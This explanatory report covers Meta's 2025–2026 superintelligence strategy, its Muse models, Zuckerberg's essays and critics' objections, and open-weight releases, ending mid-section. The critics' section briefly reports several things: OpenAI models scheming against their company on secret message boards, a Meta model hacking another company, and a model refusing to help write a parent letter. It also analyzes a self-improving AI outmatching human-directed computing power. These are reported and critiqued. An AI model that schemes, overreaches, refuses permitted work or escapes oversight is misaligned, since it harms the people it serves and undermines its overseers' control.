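# Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 turn to "personal superintelligence" and Meta's gigawatt data centers

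## What Zuckerberg said before 2025, and how Meta Superintelligence Labs was formed

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, combined the company's artificial intelligence work into one division with the goal of building superintelligence. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Within weeks Zuckerberg announced data center clusters of a gigawatt and more, and published a letter promising everyone "personal superintelligence", a superintelligent agent that each person directs toward their own goals. Meta was known for releasing its models openly, but he wrote in the letter that it would be careful about which ones it released this way.

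Few chief executives of a company this size could order such a change alone. Zuckerberg can because he controls 61% of Meta's votes, though he owns about 13% of the company, according to figures Fortune printed beside Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). His share of the votes is larger because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) notes that the term has no agreed formal definition. Meta has given no measurable threshold for it. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence, an equally loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of work. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. A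 model has open weights when anyone may download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines, which Zuckerberg usually calls "open source". Meta began releasing its Llama family of language models with open weights in 2023, and its standing in AI rested largely on them.

### Danger, aims and timing, 2017 to 2024

Zuckerberg made his best-known early statement on AI risk on July 23, 2017, while answering questions live on Facebook during a backyard barbecue. Someone raised the views of Elon Musk, who had called AI a fundamental risk to human civilization. Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic, that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". He predicted that AI would bring many improvements to people's quality of life within five to ten years (Axios, 2017). Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had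 talked to Zuckerberg about this and added, "His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg posted about a Facebook AI paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) interpreted as a response to Musk.

The short version of the quarrel makes Zuckerberg sound more dismissive than he was. In a longer quotation printed by The Next Web (2017), he went on to acknowledge that people can use technology for good and bad, and that "you need to be careful about how you build it". He rejected predictions of catastrophe. He made his own prediction about daily life, but did not say with it how capable the machines would become.

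In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and make it widely available, but he set no date. In an interview The Verge published the same day, he declined to give a short definition of general intelligence, stressed breadth of ability over any particular level, and doubted that crossing a specific threshold would feel that profound.

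That June, speaking to Kane Sutter, a video creator who publishes as Kallaway, Zuckerberg complained about competitors in the technology industry who talk of building one true AI for everybody, and compared them to people who think they are creating God. He expected many different AIs, made by and for different people. The "personal" in personal superintelligence continues that view. But before 2025 he had not told anyone that superintelligence was near, or organized the company around it.

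### Why the change came when it did

Meta had fallen behind. The first Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did worse than people had expected. Critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures because the version of Llama 4 it entered on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family. It also had no "reasoning" model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. Several of the researchers behind Llama had left for competitors. Fortune, which reported most of this, also reported that Meta had tried and failed to buy the startups Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity AI.

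After failing to buy a laboratory, Zuckerberg hired people to form one. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* recounts. The price valued Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models, at about $29 billion. Meta did not take control of the firm, but Alexandr Wang, its co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta as part of the deal. Meta also reportedly put billions into the venture fund of Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, to recruit him.

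OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said signing bonuses for individual researchers reached $100 million. His figure deserves some caution, since he was losing staff to these offers and had a reason to make them sound mercenary. OpenAI was alarmed, though. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and Goldman reported that the company had begun to adjust its pay in response.

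### The memo of June 30, 2025

Zuckerberg announced the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), in a staff memo that Fortune obtained and published in full. MSL brought together the teams that built Meta's large foundation models, the AI product teams and FAIR, the company's fundamental research group, and added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Friedman would partner with him and run AI products and applied research, though the details of his role were not settled. Goldman considered Wang a risky choice because he is not a computer scientist and would be leading many people who are.

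The memo named eleven researchers who had just joined or were about to.

| Researcher | Came from | Earlier work, as Zuckerberg described it |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode, o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
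| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3, o4-mini |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1; perception research |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pre-training for Gemini, reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference; earlier 11 years at Meta |
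| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | Technical lead for its voice, Maya; former Google Fellow |

Seven of the eleven hires came from OpenAI, and eight had worked on reasoning models, which Meta lacked. The hires look more like an attempt to fix Llama's weaknesses than a plan to build something beyond human ability.

Zuckerberg wrote little about superintelligence itself in the memo. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that this would begin "a new era for humanity". The only reason he gave was that AI progress was accelerating. He didn't define superintelligence or say when it would arrive. Eighteen months earlier he had doubted that any one threshold would feel profound, so this was a change of tone, but he did not explain to his staff what had changed his mind.

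He argued that Meta was "uniquely positioned" to win. Its business could pay for more computing power than smaller labs could afford, its products reached billions of people, it led in AI glasses, and its company structure let it act with greater "conviction and boldness". The point about company structure presumably refers to his own voting control. The financial advantage held only over smaller labs. Goldman noted that Microsoft and Google were also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, and that OpenAI planned to invest $500 billion with partners.

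Two of his commitments were specific enough to check. He said work would continue on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that the new lab would try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He did better on the second commitment than the first. The Llama updates seem never to have been released, since Meta's next model, in April 2026, was its first in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

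### Reorganizations, layoffs and departures

In July 2025 Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL, and in August Meta replaced the structure in the memo with four groups: a small lab for frontier models under Wang; FAIR; products and applied research under Friedman; and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, but none from Wang's lab.

Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He had founded FAIR in 2013 and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. He had argued for years that large language models, the approach MSL was spending its money on, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he was the best-known critic of that approach inside Meta. He left to start a company that would build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

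In 2026 the upheaval spread to the rest of the company. Meta laid off 8,000 employees and moved 7,000 others to AI teams, as *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026) reported in June. Some of the transfers went badly. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had drafted accomplished engineers in the 6,500-person unit to label data, and that the chief technology officer had called the reorganization "atrocious".

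A second wave of layoffs was to follow, on the theory that AI agents could take over much of the work, but accounts differ on how firm the plan was. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, describes an option, called Project OT, to cut some teams by up to 60%. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, summarizes a Reuters investigation and describes a decision that Meta's leaders had made and Zuckerberg then reversed, leaving morale low. Both say that Zuckerberg dropped the plan, and Stan says he did so because the agents had delivered less than Meta expected. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, says more bluntly that the AI was not good enough. This is some of the most telling evidence of how close Meta's technology was to its stated goal in mid-2026, because the company had a strong financial incentive to conclude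 the opposite.

Researchers kept joining and leaving Meta. Luke Metz joined MSL from OpenAI in August 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Two weeks later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new models and its assistant, Muse.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Wang's team had built it over nine months under the code name Avocado, and Meta told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), that it was a major upgrade over Llama 4. The model accepts text, speech and images and produces text. Unlike Llama, it was released without open weights. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking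 firm Artificial Analysis, placing it in the top five, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did best on health questions and on tasks that mix text with images, and lagged in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Gizmodo judged in *Meta's First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn't Exactly Spark Joy* that Meta was back in the race but not challenging for first place in most categories.

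Meta claimed that Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). Muse Spark 1.3, released on September 2, was the fourth release in five months. Its strongest version scored 62 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third, behind two Claude models from Anthropic (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Most developers could not try that version because it was in limited preview for Meta's partners. Still, the lab had no reasoning model in June 2025 and was close to the leaders fourteen months later.

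On October 12, 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger sibling, Muse Wonder Full, both trained at its Prometheus data center in Ohio. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks. It stressed the model's memory, which carries what it learns about a user from one conversation to the next, and its persistence on hard tasks. Meta also tried to show that the gains extended beyond the kinds of task it had targeted late in training, by plotting scores on those tasks against scores on tasks it had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta credited to a larger, stronger base model. Since Meta chose both sets of tasks and plotted only its own models, the result is evidence about progress within the company but doesn't establish how the model ranks against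 competitors.

Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published that month. By that description, the lab reached the frontier about fifteen months after the memo, which roughly fits "the next year or so". But "frontier" is a loose term. The Decoder had already applied it to Muse Spark in April, and Muse Spark 1.3 had ranked higher in September than Muse Wonder did after its release.

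Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on October 27, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable. The drop from 62 for Muse Spark 1.3 to 44 for Muse Wonder therefore does not mean that Meta's models got worse. The new version combines nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. The coding tasks include changes to real software projects, graded on whether a maintainer would accept them, and the science tasks include research-level physics problems. The general ability tasks cover hard academic questions and factual knowledge, with credit for not making things up. The index gives no separate weight to memory across a user's conversations, which Meta advertises.

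In November 2026 Muse Wonder scored 44 on this index at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The score of 44 is not for Muse Wonder Full, which might well score higher overall. Full led every model that Artificial Analysis measured on GDP.pdf, a knowledge-work benchmark that is one of the index's nine tests and counts for 5% of the total. But the 21-point gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 is wide, and price explains little of it. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 in October for $1.27.

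Meta did better among cheap models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember on November 9 as a model for the routine work that agents repeat all day. Muse Ember scored 36 at 14 cents per task. No other model scored as high for as little, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost almost three times as much for the same score. For a company that hopes to run an agent for each of several billion people, low cost may matter more than a few points among the top models. Muse Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of the factual questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them.

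## The argument for personal superintelligence, and the objections to it

Zuckerberg first argued that everyone should have a superintelligent agent in a letter of about 600 words, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025. He wrote mostly about what people should use superintelligence for. In August 2026 he wrote an essay more than ten times as long, in which he also argued that giving superintelligence to everyone was the way to make it safe.

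### The letter of July 30, 2025

Zuckerberg wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but "undeniable" and said superintelligence was "now in sight". He did not name the systems or give a measurement, so nobody outside the company could test the observation. He also gave no reason to expect the improvement to continue and speed up, as it would have to do to lead to superintelligence.

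Zuckerberg wrote that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology had since freed much of humanity to choose other pursuits. He said that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to direct toward their own aims, from making things to being a better friend.

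Such an agent would be most useful if it knew its owner deeply. Zuckerberg therefore predicted that glasses, which can pick up what the wearer sees and hears, would become "our primary computing devices". Meta sells such glasses. Futurism quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who found glasses a boring vision of a future with superintelligence.

Zuckerberg spent only a few sentences on safety, promising to be rigorous about new risks and careful about open releases. He ended by calling the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for whether superintelligence would empower people or replace large parts of society.

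Zuckerberg gave investors a more commercial account that day. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he listed five business opportunities in AI, starting with advertising, which the letter does not mention. A new recommendation model had raised ad conversions, the actions that advertisers pay for, by roughly 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

### Which forecasts can be checked

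Much of Zuckerberg's letter states values that evidence can't refute, such as the view that people should direct powerful technology toward what they care about, or that a free society should empower them. His forecasts are easier to test, but most are still hard to hold him to. Sales and usage figures could show whether glasses replace phones, but he set no date. Surveys could show whether people spend less time in productivity software, but he expected this "if trends continue". People will still disagree about whether this decade was decisive long after it ends.

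The most important forecast, that superintelligence will arrive, has no date and no test for whether it has come true. On the investor call, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is a very high standard.

Zuckerberg talked more freely about timing elsewhere. Two weeks before the letter, he said in an interview that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years (Shein, 2025, *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*), which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. On the day of the letter, he told investors it was probably years away rather than quarters (Axios, 2025, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*).

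In September 2025, Zuckerberg explained on a podcast why he would plan for superintelligence to arrive early. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he thought there was a greater risk that a company would build for superintelligence in five years and be out of position if it came in three (Fortune, 2025). In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that others' estimates ranged from a few years to seven or longer, and that if the wait was long, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business.

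This argument rests on the consequences of being wrong, so it can justify building early even if early superintelligence is unlikely. It also means Zuckerberg never committed to a date. If 2028 passes without superintelligence, he can fairly say that he only planned for the possibility.

Zuckerberg's predictions about Meta's own models were easier to check. In January 2026 he said he expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier over the course of the year", according to Fortune (2026). The models improved quickly, but by his own description none reached the frontier before Muse Wonder in October.

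Meanwhile, Zuckerberg kept up the larger promise. South (2026) reported in June, in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*, that he had opened an earnings call by saying Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". In August he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". A year earlier he had talked of two to three years, so the date was not obviously any closer.

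### From a promise to a theory of safety

Zuckerberg published a short version of his new argument in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, 2026, and the full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on August 10. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarized the short version. In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, he told Heath (2026) that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and that he wanted people to know his values before the models arrived. He saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch.

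He argued that because people want different things and some of their interests conflict, a single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concluded that trying to perfect one is a mistake. In his view, safety should come from a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other, as they do in a democracy, and this requires everyone to have a superintelligence.

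He is right that no system can satisfy everyone, but it doesn't follow that every central system would be equally bad. Courts and legislatures also put some values ahead of others, and some do it far better than others. He also confuses the question of whose values an AI should serve with the question of whether its makers can get it to serve anyone's values reliably. The second problem remains no matter how many people have their own AI.

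Casey Newton similarly objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed to recent cases in which OpenAI models had schemed against the company on secret message boards.

Some of the essay echoes Zuckerberg's remarks from 2017 and 2024. He still found it "surprising" that so many AI developers talked of doom, and told Axios that centralization worried him more than any specific risk others raised. But he now described a catastrophe too, in which one self-improving system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. In 2017 his remedy was for developers to be careful how they build AI, whereas in 2026 he put most of his trust in distributing it widely.

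### One owner, everyone and the cases in between

Zuckerberg supported the theory with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. If only one person had superintelligent hacking skills, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, defenders would secure every system. If only one business had superintelligence, it would beat all its competitors, but universal access would make the economy more dynamic.

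Each time, Zuckerberg compares a single owner with universal access. He leaves out the most likely case, in which almost everyone has some access and a few have much more. The outcome of a lawsuit depends on the difference in access between the two sides. If a tenant has a free AI agent and the landlord can pay for a hundred times the computing power, the gap between them could be wider than it is now.

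The essay itself proposes unequal access. Meta would give free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg also wanted law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models. He proposed that AI labs give the government partly trained versions of new models so it could secure critical systems early. These may be good ideas, but they show that his theory depends on the right people having an advantage, which equal access would not give them.

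Several critics attacked this point. Brandtzaeg (2026) argued in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that auctions allocate by purchasing power, not need, and that the companies that own the infrastructure still decide which models exist and how they behave. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, noted in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that four other companies reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Goodman wants rules for fair access, some publicly controlled computing power, and disclosure of who gets the rest.

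Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, raised a more basic obstacle in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026). He wrote that a third of the world's people have no internet access and that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home. He also asked how Zuckerberg could advocate a balance of power while Meta spent tens of millions of dollars opposing candidates who favor AI regulation.

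Equal access would not settle every case either. Defenders benefit from shared hacking tools only if they repair systems faster than attackers can break them. Zuckerberg had some evidence that they can, since open-source software has a good security record and the AI company Hugging Face had recently used open models to fix vulnerabilities. For biology, a harder case, he proposed controlling dangerous materials and speeding up cures, and said the strategy should change if harmful examples appeared. He was reassured that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely had, but those people did not have help from a superintelligent AI. Newton objected that the plan does not address harms that leave no chance to try again, such as an engineered pandemic.

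Zuckerberg argued that employment could grow. He reasoned that computing power will always be limited, so people will use it to invent new things rather than automate existing work if invention is worth more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already objected in response to the 2025 letter that business owners would have personal superintelligence too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can" (Futurism).

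Adler's objection is hard to answer because an employer only needs to consider whether an agent costs less than a worker, not whether automation is the best use of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg's own forecast was conditional, since he expected a much harder transition if labs focused on automating knowledge work took the lead. Meta's layoffs in 2026 show how hard it may be to separate invention from automation.

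### Adoption as proof of alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Zuckerberg complained that most labs use alignment to enforce a central set of values, and mentioned a model that refused to help with a letter to parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He wanted agents to pursue their users' goals, within legal and safety limits.

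He then reasoned that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. So if billions of people are using and scrutinizing superintelligent agents, he concluded, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

This argument holds only if people do not adopt agents that work against them, and Meta's history gives reason to doubt that. More than 3.4 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in June 2025, according to Meta. Yet a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platforms, as Brandtzaeg recounted. People use a product because it is free or their friends use it, and they may not notice a harm for years. Users would probably notice an agent that emptied their bank accounts, but they would have more trouble noticing one that nudged them toward a particular brand.

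Austin worried about that because advertisers could pay to influence a free assistant's recommendations. Zuckerberg did not address this concern. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his essay and none of "advertising". He did promise a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Axios reported that Meta's policies at the time let it train on nearly every conversation with its assistant, though it had added an incognito mode.

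An agent can also harm other people by serving its user faithfully. Austin asked what happens when people value bullying, or want help planning to oppress a whole community. Zuckerberg's "legal and safety boundaries" might rule this out, but he didn't say what they are or who would set them. A company that sets them for billions of people is still choosing between conflicting values, which is what he criticized other labs for doing.

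Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that anyone could control such systems. A Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Aguirre asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. The incident has little bearing on how widely AI should be distributed, but it matters to Zuckerberg's theory because agents can balance power among people only if they do what those people want.

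Some people inside Meta also wanted to slow AI development. Platformer reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government for a framework to slow it.

### Self-improvement and the arithmetic of power

Zuckerberg's account of alignment leaves out AI engaged in recursive self-improvement, which he wrote is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". Such a system has no users who could abandon it, so we can't use adoption to judge whether it is safe. He thought such systems were acceptable as long as people held more power overall.

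He also explained why that might fail. Any lab that refused to let its AI improve itself would fall behind. A self-improving system might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, so one with a fraction of the world's computing power could outmatch everyone else combined.

This calculation is the report's, not Zuckerberg's. Suppose a share *s* of the world's computing power runs *m* times as efficiently as the rest. It then provides *sm*/(*sm* + 1 − *s*) of the total effective computing power. If *s* is 10% and *m* is 100, that share is 10/(10 + 0.9), or about 92%.

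| Share of the world's computing power | Effective share at 10 times the efficiency | Effective share at 100 times the efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |

This makes the crude assumption that intelligence adds up in proportion to computing power, as Zuckerberg's example does. At a multiplier of 100, about 1% of the world's computing power would match all the rest. Even a multiplier of ten makes a large difference. In October 2026 Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse, Meta's assistant, ten times as efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). That target is for a single product, and he did not present it as the result of self-improvement.

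The best reply is that the leader would not stay ahead for long. Zuckerberg wrote elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy innovations "within months". If everyone else also became 100 times as efficient, the leader's share would fall back to 10%. Even an 11-fold improvement by everyone else would bring it down to about 50%.

Even if competitors can copy a leading system within months, that may be too slow if the system keeps improving in the meantime. Zuckerberg called a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and Meta took about fourteen months to recover, even with researchers hired from its competitors. Copying is easiest when a lab releases its models, because others can study them or train on their answers. It would be slowest if a lab kept its best system to itself, which Zuckerberg considered the most dangerous case.

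Zuckerberg proposed that the labs and cloud companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's goals. Heath had not heard another head of a frontier lab treat self-improvement as a matter of allocating capital. But people could direct most of the computing power and still have only a small share of the intelligence. If 10% went to a self-improving system that used each unit of computing power 100 times as effectively, people would direct the other 90% but have only 8% of the effective computing power. The plan can work only if the labs quickly pass the gains on to everyone's personal agents, and Zuckerberg did not commit Meta to a schedule for that.

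### Support for the aim, doubts about Meta

Although the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) has campaigned against Meta's business model, it agreed with Zuckerberg about the dangers of centralization. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, argued that people need open AI systems to understand and resist attacks on voting systems and public benefits. But if everyone used AI that Meta designed, he said, "then we will have lost". He suspected that Meta would copy Google's approach with Android, giving software away to win the market and then adding parts that it controls. Brandtzaeg also agreed with Zuckerberg that nobody should build a single central superintelligence.

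*Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, was among the more sympathetic responses to Meta. Frazier thought Zuckerberg was right to challenge the idea that a few people at a few labs should decide how AI spreads, and welcomed a developer that builds for individuals when others build mainly for large companies. But fewer than 3% of American households pay for AI tools, and investors were funding agents that automate jobs.

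Frazier's greater doubt was whether Meta would follow through. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, then ended the program. The Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about what people may post, has largely fallen short of expectations. In a 2012 letter, Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would help people build and maintain relationships, but Americans now spend more time online and less time with each other.

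## What Meta releases openly, and who decides

Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence should be spread widely, so Meta's releases are a test of whether he means it. In 2024 he described open weights as essential to a good future. Meta then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. By October it was publishing the weights of large models again, but not of its best model.

### The 2024 promise and its exceptions

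In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". As Nolan (2025) recounts in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would give more people access to AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and spread the technology more evenly and safely. He also had business reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue the way it would for a closed developer. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones.

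Llama was less open than the term "open source" suggests. Under the Llama 3.1 license, most people could download and modify the model and sell products built on it. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, in practice Meta's largest competitors, needed Meta's permission, and everyone had to follow Meta's list of prohibited uses. Open-source licenses normally don't restrict who can use the software or for what purpose, so many people don't consider Llama open source.

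Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In April 2024, three months before the letter, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed qualitatively and releasing them seemed irresponsible. When he wrote in July 2025 that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source", he was repeating that exception, which mattered more now that he believed superintelligence was in sight.

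Zuckerberg told investors on the day of the 2025 letter that his thinking had not particularly changed. He said Meta had always released some models and held back others, and that he expected it to remain a leader in open source. He also gave a reason for holding models back that was not in the letter. Some had grown too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether releasing those would mainly help competitors.

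### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

When Muse Spark came out in April 2026, anyone could use it free on Meta's site and in its AI app. Only selected partners could use it through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model on Meta's servers. Meta did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, according to *Life After Llama*, and many developers who had built on Llama were worried. Fortune (2026) described the model as primarily an in-house tool, "at least for the moment".

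That July, Meta began selling outside developers access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its new Meta Model API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. On August 10, it released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg published his long essay the same day, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that MSL was up and running.

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta chose the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license that lets companies of any size use, change and sell the model with few conditions. These terms are more open than those of any Llama model.

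Meta made Glimmer by distillation, in which developers collect a large "teacher" model's answers to many prompts and train a smaller "student" model to give similar ones. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs and used training data with long texts and many examples of agents at work. It then refined the model with further distillation and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The student is far cheaper to run, but it has too little capacity to hold all of the teacher's knowledge.

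When a company releases only the student, outsiders can't study the larger teacher model's weights, strip out its safeguards, retrain it or sell it in competition with the company. The student's weaker abilities also limit the harm it can do if someone misuses it. The release of Muse Glimmer therefore showed that Meta was willing to publish weights again, but not that it would publish those of a strong model.

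Labs can also distill each other's models by collecting their answers. The Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that did this to American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In his essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and opposed restricting access to foreign open models. This is consistent with his support for open source, but it also benefits Meta, since a lab that is catching up has more to learn from others' models than the leader does.

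Alexandr Wang had promised that Muse Spark 1.2 would get open weights too, and Meta released them on October 15, 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the freedom to run it at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with a terabyte of memory between them. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 816 gigabytes of that. Few homes have such machines, so most people will rent the model from a hosting company. But they can choose among several hosts, and Meta can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

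Muse Spark Open's license is stricter than Glimmer's. Meta wrote its own license, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Chen (2026) mentions the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

| Model | Release | How outsiders can use it | Terms for the weights |
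|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Download | Llama license |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Meta's apps; API for selected partners | Not released |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Meta Model API | Not released |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Summer 2026; weights on October 15 | API or download | Muse Model License |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2, 2026 | Meta Model API | Not released |
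| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Hosted service | Not released |

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had already released two newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier and Muse Wonder three days earlier. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance. Muse Wonder's weights were still closed in early December.

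### Safety, competition and revenue

Zuckerberg's remark that MSL was now "up and running" suggests that Meta had stopped releasing open models because it was rebuilding its lab. That explains why it had little to release in late 2025, but not why it didn't release Muse Spark's weights once the model was finished.

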